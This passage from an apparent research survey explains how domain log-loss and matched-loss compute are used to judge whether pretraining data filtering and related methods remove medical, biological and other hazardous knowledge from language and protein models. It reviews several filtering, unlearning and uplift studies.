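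A domain score is still an average, and most words in a specialised text are ordinary. Suppose 5% of the tokens in chemistry articles require knowledge of chemistry, and this knowledge saves 3 bits on each of them. The average saving over all tokens is 0.15 bits, or about 0.04 bits per byte if a token averages 4 bytes. An evaluator who scores only the tokens that require chemistry would measure the full 3 bits.

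There are several ways to choose the tokens. LongPPL selects them by how much they depend on distant text. Moon and colleagues suggest tracking the loss on byte sequences separately from the loss on ordinary tokens that are equally common in the training data. This would show whether the byte sequences are harder to learn or just rarer. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) grouped its test questions by how often their words occurred in the training text, and found that models did much worse on rare words.

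An evaluator can avoid choosing in advance how to group the tokens by publishing the surprisal of every token in the test set. Other researchers could then group them by subject, by frequency or by how much two models' surprisals differ. This works only for subjects that appear in the test text, so a general collection may still need extra documents on the rarest subjects.

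## Can loss on specialised text measure hazardous knowledge?

Domain loss, the log-loss on text about a single subject, can show that one model predicts text about a hazardous subject worse than another, even when both models are too weak to pass a test on that subject. Researchers mostly use it to check whether keeping a subject out of the training data has worked. They often express the difference in loss as a ratio of training computation, and a fairly modest difference can correspond to a ratio in the thousands.

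### Small models and hazard benchmarks

Some developers filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data, so that a model never learns it. To test a filter, researchers train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then compare them. Training is expensive, so the models are usually small.

The standard test is WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used it on medium-sized models at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering the pretraining data lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points and filtering removed 2.9 of them. The margins of error were 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real,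 but even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points. The test could not measure the effect of filtering on a smaller model that already scored 25%.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that their smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that the scores could not show whether filtering had an effect. They therefore compared these models by loss.

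Loss has no chance level, so it can still distinguish between models that score near chance on exams, as bits per byte on the correct answers does for mathematics and programming benchmarks. If one model gives the correct medical term a probability of 1/100 and another gives it 1/400, neither would do well in an exam, but their surprisals differ by 2 bits.

### Forget domains, retain domains and stand-ins

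Researchers call the subject they want to remove the forget domain, and everything the model should still know the retain domain. They need the loss on both. If a filtered model's loss is 0.4 nats higher than the unfiltered model's on medical text, the forget domain, but also 0.4 nats higher on everything else, the filter has made the model worse in general. A good filter gives a high loss on the forget domain for a given loss on the retain domain.

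The retain domain should include close neighbours of the forget domain, because a crude filter does the most damage there. The forget domain is often a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from models trained on Wikipedia and measured the loss on biology articles and on other topics.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and biology as its neighbour. They say they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine mostly follows the topics of the exams they planned to use. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

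Medical text is far more common in training data than text about a truly hazardous subject such as weapons. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of the training documents as medical. Small models may learn almost nothing about a rare subject even without a filter, as Gu and colleagues found with their invented biographies. A filter would then have little knowledge to remove, and neither loss nor a benchmark could show how it would perform on a larger model. Using a common subject like medicine as a stand-in gives a measurable effect, but the size of that effect may not be the same for a rarer subject.

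### Removing documents or removing tokens

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on the medical tests after training on ordinary web pages.

The simplest filter drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. This wastes non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It also lets some medical text through, because about 77% of all documents had some medical tokens.

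Token filtering acts on the medical words and phrases within a document. Rathi and Radford tried two versions:

- In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but receives no training in predicting them.
- In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got these labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found about 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Labelling tokens this way was too slow for the full training text, so they trained a small classifier on the labels and ran that instead.

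Rathi and Radford measured loss on three sets of text: medical articles, biology preprints, and papers on other sciences and philosophy. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a chat model, to check the sets for documents that belonged elsewhere. They then used their feature method to remove unrelated tokens, so the medical loss is an average over mostly medical words. This makes it more sensitive than most domain scores, which ordinary words dilute. But the loss is then measured on the same kind of token that the token filter targeted, which may make token filtering look somewhat more effective than it would on whole articles.

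They first compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. At the same medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering. They then trained models of every size and found that both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. For the largest, they report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering about 30-fold.

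### How matched-loss compute works

These factors come from a measure called matched-loss compute, the amount of training computation at which an ordinary, unfiltered model reaches the same loss as the filtered one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their medical loss against their training computation, with logarithmic scales on both axes.
2. Connect the points with straight lines, to estimate the loss of an ordinary model at any computation in between.
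3. Measure the filtered model's medical loss, and find the computation at which the ordinary curve has the same loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's own training computation by this number. The result is the slowdown.

Suppose an ordinary model's medical loss is 3.2 nats per token after 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and 2.8 after 10¹⁹. A filtered model trained with 10¹⁹ operations has a medical loss of 3.2. Its matched-loss compute is 10¹⁷, so the filter has slowed its learning of medicine 100-fold. Smaller gaps give these results:

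| Filtered model's medical loss at 10¹⁹ operations | Matched-loss compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 10¹⁹ | none |
| 2.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4-fold |
| 3.0 | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ | 11-fold |
| 3.1 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 33-fold |
| 3.2 | 10¹⁷ | 100-fold |

Each further 0.1 nats multiplies the slowdown by about three. The factors grow this fast because the ordinary curve is so flat. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper, reports that loss falls as a power of the training computation, with diminishing returns. If the ordinary model's loss is k · C^(−α) after C operations, then

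slowdown = (filtered loss / ordinary loss)^(1/α),

where both losses are for models trained with the same computation. In the example α is 0.029, so 1/α is about 34.5, and a loss only 1% above the ordinary one already means a 1.4-fold slowdown.

The same gap gives a much smaller slowdown on a steeper curve. If the ordinary loss fell from 3.2 to 2.0 over the same range, a filtered model with a loss of 2.4 would also be 0.4 nats behind, but its slowdown would be only 6-fold. Slowdowns for different subjects are not directly comparable, because the ordinary curve may be steeper for one than for another.

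Rathi and Radford cite two earlier sources for the comparison, Shilov and colleagues and *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had used the same idea to measure progress. It estimates how much computation developers saved by adopting the Chinchilla scaling law, which better balances model size and training text. Reaching the same loss under the older rule would take 1.75 times as much computation for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for the far larger PaLM.

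### What do 7,000-fold and 30-fold mean?

With the slope from the invented example, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 10% above the ordinary model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 29% above it. If the ordinary loss were 2.8 nats, the two filtered models would have losses of about 3.1 and 3.6. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the increase in loss is only about three times as large. The real slope for medical text may differ, but on any flat curve, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in slowdown.

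The difference is easier to understand in terms of model size. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with around 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it does about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million. Token removal therefore caused a severe loss of ability, since a model with 22 million parameters has very little knowledge of any subject. The model with document filtering has probably kept a good deal of its medical knowledge.

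The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain than the 30-fold one. By the same rule, the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters is about a 900-fold range in computation. A 7,000-fold reduction from the largest model falls below the smallest ordinary model in the series, so the estimate probably depends on extending the line past the data. Errors in the slope also change large factors more than small ones. If the true exponent were 10% larger, the 30-fold figure would fall to 22-fold and the 7,000-fold figure to about 3,100-fold, though the ranking of the two filters would not change.

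A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that the model has 1/7,000 as much medical knowledge, or that someone with a copy of it would need 7,000 times the computation to teach it medicine. Relearning starts from a model that has already learned the language and much else, and researchers test relearning separately.

The two models also match only in average loss, so they may differ in which text they predict well. The 22-million-parameter model predicts all kinds of text poorly. The filtered model was trained on a great deal of biology and chemistry, so it may do better where general science helps and worse where the text depends on a drug name or a diagnosis.

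### Why the slowdown grows with size

Filtering had more effect on larger models because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Suppose the ordinary model's medical loss is proportional to C^(−a) and the filtered model's to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is smaller than a. To match a filtered model trained with compute C, an ordinary model needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the slowdown grows as C^(1 − b/a). If b is half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. If a and b were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size.

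Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They say future work should test models with more than 7 billion parameters. The evidence so far covers only models much smaller than current ones.

Because matched-loss compute works for small models, Rathi and Radford could also use it to compare many versions of a filter, which would have taken too much compute with models large enough to take exams. In their experiments, which used models with up to 521 million parameters, switching the filter on only after 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. They also reversed some of the classifier's labels at random. A small rise in the error rate from near zero made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less.

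### Do the filtered models give worse answers?

Rathi and Radford caution that loss "is somewhat 'privileged' by loss masking". Masking stops training the model to predict medical tokens, and the medical loss measures how well it predicts them. The loss would rise even if the model had learned some medicine in another way. The model still receives those tokens as input during training, and it may learn what they mean by using them to predict the ordinary words that follow. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. For both masking and removal, they wanted a test that the filter had not affected so directly.

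They therefore gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice exams, after briefly training them on about 122,000 questions from other tests to teach them the format. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance, while the unfiltered model did substantially better. Scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. Results were similar when they counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

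The exam scores confirm that filtering removed usable knowledge, but they are a poor measure of how much. Models with document filtering and models with token filtering both scored near chance on the entrance exam questions, although their losses differed greatly. On the licensing exam and the medical part of MMLU, the models with token filtering did score lower than those with document filtering.

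The two filters differed more clearly on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them medical questions that people commonly search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. According to the main text, token filtering made the replies 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's. A figure caption in the same paper gives drops of up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for coherence and relevance. Document filtering degraded the replies less. All the models replied about equally well to ordinary instructions unrelated to medicine, although this comparison used only one training run of each.

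Some of the wrong answers show what kind of knowledge was missing. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms and how long they last. The model trained with token removal treated a cold as a low temperature and gave figures in degrees. Its grammar was fine, and it had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" from the rest of its training text.

These replies are good evidence that the medical loss reflected a real difference in ability, and both measures favour the same filter. But the replies come from models of a single size, so the loss is still the only evidence for the smaller models. We also can't infer how much worse a model's answers will be from how much more slowly it learns. In this case, learning slowed by a factor of thousands, while correctness fell by a factor of 10 to 20.

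### Testing closer to the hazard

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering with questions about biological hazards instead of a stand-in. This required larger models, so they trained several with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, continuing until the unfiltered one answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Training each one took nearly 60 times as much computation as training Rathi and Radford's largest model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

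Even a score of 50% was hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore built two stricter tests from the same questions. The first excluded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second kept 1,076 questions and never showed the model the options together. It counted the answer with the lowest perplexity, corrected for length, as the model's choice.

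The second test uses log-loss only to pick an answer, so its scores can still be compared with chance, and the filtered models scored at chance. Filtering also lowered the score on the first test, but less than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a network's internal response to hazardous text. Scores on general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall, even though the strictest filter removed more than 8% of the training documents.

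This is more direct evidence about hazardous subjects than loss on medical articles. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the questions cover facts related to biological threats, and that causing real harm may require other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images.

A benchmark score can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting the scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. Domain loss probably has a similar weakness, since a model that picks up a field's style and vocabulary will predict articles in that field better without knowing more facts about it.

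Researchers have since measured loss on dual-use subjects directly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models in which separate groups of neurons learn from text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. A developer can delete any of these groups after training. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the training data at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without the group widened as the models grew. One limitation listed in the post is that these tests measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks.

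Neither kind of test measures what a model can do with information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. Their filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model with a high loss on a subject can therefore still answer questions about it if someone gives it the right document or lets it search for one.

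## Does a high loss on hazardous text show that the knowledge is absent?

A high loss alone can't show that the knowledge is absent, because a model can give low probabilities to the words in hazardous texts for other reasons. The model may have the knowledge but give the subject's words artificially low probabilities, or a few tokens may have become so improbable that they account for the whole rise in the average loss. To separate these cases, researchers correct the probabilities, compare the loss token by token, and measure how much the loss falls with further training.

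Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on a 1,000-token article, and three altered models each have a loss of 3.0, which is 500 nats more in total. The first altered model has lost the knowledge of which technical term fits where, so its loss rises by 5 nats on each of the article's 100 technical terms. The second still has this knowledge, but the alteration divided the probability of every technical term by about 150, which also adds 5 nats per term. In the third, the loss rises by 50 nats on each of 10 tokens and is unchanged on the other 990.

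All three have the same domain loss. But on a multiple-choice exam on the technical terms, the second model would do as well as the ordinary one, because dividing every option's probability by the same number doesn't change which option is most probable.

### Correcting artificially low probabilities

Shilov and colleagues tested for all three cases in a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the subject to be removed. In each layer they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 other units. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. After training, the researchers set the reserved part's parameters to zero.

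Deleting part of a network can disturb its predictions in ways that have little to do with knowledge. If the deleted part normally raised the probability of "enzyme", that word may end up even less probable than under random guessing, and the loss then exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a logit bias. A logit is the score a network computes for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They added a fixed number b(w) to the score of each token w, which changes the probability q(w) to

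q′(w) = q(w) · exp(b(w)) / Σ q(v) · exp(b(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The bias is the same in every context. It can make "enzyme" more probable everywhere, but it can't tell the model where the word belongs.

Suppose the next word is always one of two technical terms, each right half the time. Two models both give 99% of their probability to ordinary words. One knows the right term and gives it 0.9% and the other term 0.1%, while the second model gives each 0.5%. A bias that multiplies the weight of both terms by 1,000 has these effects:

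| Model | Right term, before | Surprisal | Right term, after | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge suppressed | 0.9% | 6.8 bits | 82% | 0.3 bits |
| Knowledge missing | 0.5% | 7.6 bits | 45% | 1.1 bits |

Before the correction, both models look ignorant. Afterwards, the first is usually right and the second is still guessing between the two terms.

Shilov and colleagues trained 50,257 biases, one per vocabulary token, to minimise the biology loss plus 100 times the loss on other text. The factor of 100 kept the biases from making biology words more probable at the expense of predictions on other text. They applied the same correction to models trained on filtered data. Those models had seen few biology articles, so the biases also gave them information about how common biology words are. The remaining loss mainly reflects whether a model can predict where those words occur.

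They used two filters for comparison. The weak one removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's matched-loss compute as a share of the computation an ordinary model used, so a low figure means that the model predicts the subject badly:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
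|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The biology loss stayed high after the correction, so uniformly low probabilities for biology words can't explain it. The gap between 1% and 5% is less certain because Shilov and colleagues estimated these figures from four ordinary models covering about a 56-fold range of computation, and 1% lies outside that range. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on culture, geography and history because the computation saved on biology went to training on other articles.

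Some of the high biology loss came from training, before the researchers deleted anything. With the reserved part still in place, the model's matched-loss compute on biology was only 15%, because that part was too small to learn the subject well. In another version, biology text could also change some of the shared parameters. That model's matched-loss compute was 70% before the deletion and 12% after it, so the deletion caused most of its rise in loss.

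A logit bias can only undo suppression that is the same in every context. If a model lowered the probability of the right word only in biology text, a logit bias would not restore it, and researchers would need a different test.

### Which tokens carry the rise?

Shilov and colleagues plotted the corrected losses of individual tokens in the biology test set to find out whether a few tokens had produced the high average. The model with the deleted part had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, and no long tail of extreme losses. This largely rules out the third case in the example above, in which 10 tokens add 50 nats each.

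Roland and colleagues built models with a deletable group of neurons for each dual-use subject. They took short sentences defining terms in virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and measured how much each token's loss rose when they switched off the matching group. The rise was concentrated on a few specialised words.

These findings are compatible because they address different questions. If the loss on each of 100 technical terms in a 1,000-token article rises by 5 nats, the rise is concentrated in a tenth of the tokens, but no single token dominates it. We would also expect some concentration if the knowledge were missing, because most words in a specialised text are ordinary. A rise spread evenly over all words, including "the" and "of", would instead suggest that the deletion had damaged the model's English. The sentences from Roland and colleagues are only illustrations, so they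 are weaker evidence about a whole subject than a plot of every token in a test set.

The rise in loss may also come from a text's format, since research papers contain citations, formulas and section headings that are rare on ordinary web pages. To control for this, Roland and colleagues added papers on other subjects to the general training data and processed them in the same way as the specialised ones. Every model was therefore trained on papers in this format, so differences in loss should mostly reflect the subject.

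### What does relearning cost add?

Relearning time is the amount of further training a model needs before its loss on the removed subject falls to that of an ordinary model. If the knowledge is still in the network but blocked, a small adjustment may be enough. If it is missing, the model has to learn it, which should take longer. Measuring relearning time therefore helps identify context-dependent suppression, which a logit bias can't correct.

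Shilov and colleagues measured this cost for four models, with steps of the same size:

| Model | Steps to reach the ordinary biology loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after unlearning | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Unlearning here means RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. That model had learned biology from the full training data, and it needed few steps to relearn it, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. The strictly filtered model had not trained on articles about biology or neighbouring subjects, so it gives an idea of how many steps are needed when most of the knowledge was never there. Selective gradient masking matched the strictly filtered model. The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to mean much.

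Selective gradient masking had slightly raised the loss on other subjects, and a model that is worse in general might also relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with copies of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their loss on general subjects matched the masked model's. The masked model then needed about as much retraining to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first. They take this faster initial drop as a sign that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, although most of it was slow to return.

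Roland and colleagues give a clearer example of suppression. One of the methods they tested, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible on text about the unwanted subject. This produces a high loss whether or not the model still has the knowledge. A small, fixed amount of further training reversed most of the rise in loss. The same amount had much less effect on filtered models and on models with a deleted group of neurons.

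The amount of training a model needs to relearn a subject is informative only when compared with what a filtered model of the same size needs. Among the smallest models that Roland and colleagues trained, the fixed amount of further training also brought the filtered ones much closer to the ordinary loss. They attribute this partly to the fact that this amount is a larger share of a small model's total training. Fast relearning can therefore mean that the little an ordinary small model knows about a subject is quick to learn.

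If a model has removable groups of neurons, the answer also depends on the copy in question. A company can run the model with its virology group switched off but keep that group stored. The high loss then reflects what the model can do with the group off, and the knowledge is absent only from a copy that doesn't contain the group.

### Text that escapes the labels

Shilov and colleagues used a simpler experiment to estimate how much a model learns from text that a classifier fails to label. They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish.

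In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. They then trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish, and plotted the Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. The model from the first run had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two numbers:

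leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067.

By this measure, the model learned as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would learn from a 150th of it. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because its model trains normally on every token the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

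The likely reason is that the reserved part of the network also learns from unlabelled text, and the researchers later delete that part along with what it has learned. Once labelled stories have taught the reserved part Spanish, further Spanish stories mostly change the parameters that already handle the language. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how strongly each kind of story would change each part of the network.

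The figure of 965,000 is probably too low, because the leakage calculation omitted the logit-bias correction. If the deletion made Spanish words artificially improbable, the uncorrected loss would be too high, and the model would appear to have learned from fewer tokens than it had. With corrected losses, the method still removed more Spanish than a filter did whenever some of the text was unlabelled, so the advantage is real, though its size is uncertain. English and Spanish are easier to separate than biology and chemistry, which share many words and facts.

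Roland and colleagues got a similar result on more realistic subjects with 800-million-parameter models. When half of the training text had no label, filtered models had a matched-loss compute of 85% on the subjects to be removed, which means they had learned those subjects almost normally. Models with removable groups had 60%, which is a clear improvement but far from complete removal, and much less impressive than the Spanish result.

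### Loss and ability in protein models

Very few experiments measure both domain loss and practical ability in the same series of models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models trained on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of about 20 kinds of amino acid. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, which made up only 0.9% of the training sequences.

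These models don't predict the next letter. They learn to fill in hidden letters from those on both sides, and their loss on a sequence of n letters is

masked loss = (1/n) · Σ log (1/q(xᵢ | all the other letters)).

This can't be converted to bits per byte, because each prediction uses letters that a receiver decoding the text in order wouldn't have yet.

For example, in a language with only two equally likely texts, AA and BB, ordinary loss is 1 bit for the first letter and 0 for the second, and the total of 1 bit is the information needed to identify the text. Masked loss is 0 for both letters, because each can be inferred from the other. Masked losses therefore can't be compared with the losses of chatbots, though they can show that one model fills in viral proteins worse than another.

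Maiwald and colleagues also tested two abilities. The first was predicting the effects of mutations. They compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results from 31 experiments on viral proteins, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The second was predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. The table gives the effect of removing all viral proteins:

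| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in mutation score | Change in contact prediction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The loss rose by more than chance could explain at every model size, but the mutation score fell clearly only in the two largest models. One reason is that loss is the more sensitive measure, since it came from 5,161 viral sequences and the mutation score from 31 experiments. The 0.019 drop in mutation score at 150 million parameters might be real but too small to detect. Another reason is that the small models had less ability to lose. Between the smallest model and the largest, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without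 the filter but only 0.071 with it.

A statistically certain rise in loss can thus occur without a measurable fall in a related ability. At the two largest model sizes, though, both the loss and the mutation score worsened on viral proteins and changed little on non-viral ones. This is reasonable evidence that the filter removed something specific to viruses.

Contact prediction changed much less. To measure it, Maiwald and colleagues fitted a simple predictor to the models' internal activity, using 20 non-viral proteins. Viral proteins fold by the same physical rules as others, so the filtered models had probably learned much of what they needed from proteins in general. At 650 million parameters, a filter that also removed close relatives of viral proteins lowered the score by 3.60 points, while the filter in the table lowered it by 1.70.

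The rise also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise among families with at least 20 test sequences, although it made up only 18% of the viral test sequences. These figures imply a rise of roughly 0.7 nats on its proteins and about 0.05 on all the others. Retroviridae was also the only family whose mutation score clearly fell.

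The unfiltered model predicted this family best, and the loss tended to rise more on families that it predicted well. A small rise in loss on a virus can therefore mean that the unfiltered model had learned little about it in the first place. The average could easily mislead an evaluator concerned about particular pathogens. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.361 nats on one group of viruses that infect humans, but by only 0.070 nats on a separate group from official lists of dangerous pathogens.

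Loss and ability also recovered at different rates during relearning. In the largest model, restoring the loss took two to five times as much computation as restoring the mutation score. At the point when the model had recovered its average ability to rank mutations, its loss was still high. The two measurements covered different viruses, which may explain part of the difference.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they used a single design. They say nobody has yet worked out how a change in loss or in these scores would translate into biological risk, so the study can't establish a loss above which a model would be safe.

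### Does a low loss show practical ability?

A low loss on specialised text is also weak evidence of practical ability, because a few details that barely affect the score may determine whether instructions work. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte bread recipe equally well, except that one gives the correct oven temperature a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/1,024. Their losses differ by 9 bits, or about 0.002 bits per byte, but the second model will almost always generate the wrong temperature.

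Loss is also computed on an easier task than real work. The model predicts each step from the true preceding text, even if it would have written something else, so its mistakes never carry over. In a laboratory, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, and the worker has to notice it from how the sample looks. Written reports leave out much of what the worker should look for, because their writers expect readers to have learned it by practice.

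Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chat assistants help people with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on basic laboratory tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for producing a virus.

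The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with chat assistants, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. Chance could easily produce this difference (P = 0.759). Yet Hong and colleagues note that language models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments.

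Part of the trouble was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. The limits of text also played a part, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

The models may still have helped. People with access to them got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, planned after the results were in, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a large benefit.

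The trial was also too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

The trial is only indirect evidence about log-loss, because it measured people using post-trained assistants, and outsiders can't compute those models' loss on a chosen biology text. It does show that strong results on written tests need not lead to a measurable rise in completed laboratory work, even though such tests are closer to practical work than predicting articles is. It provides no evidence about models with a high loss, and little about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. Developers have also released stronger models since the trial, and Hong and colleagues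 warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.
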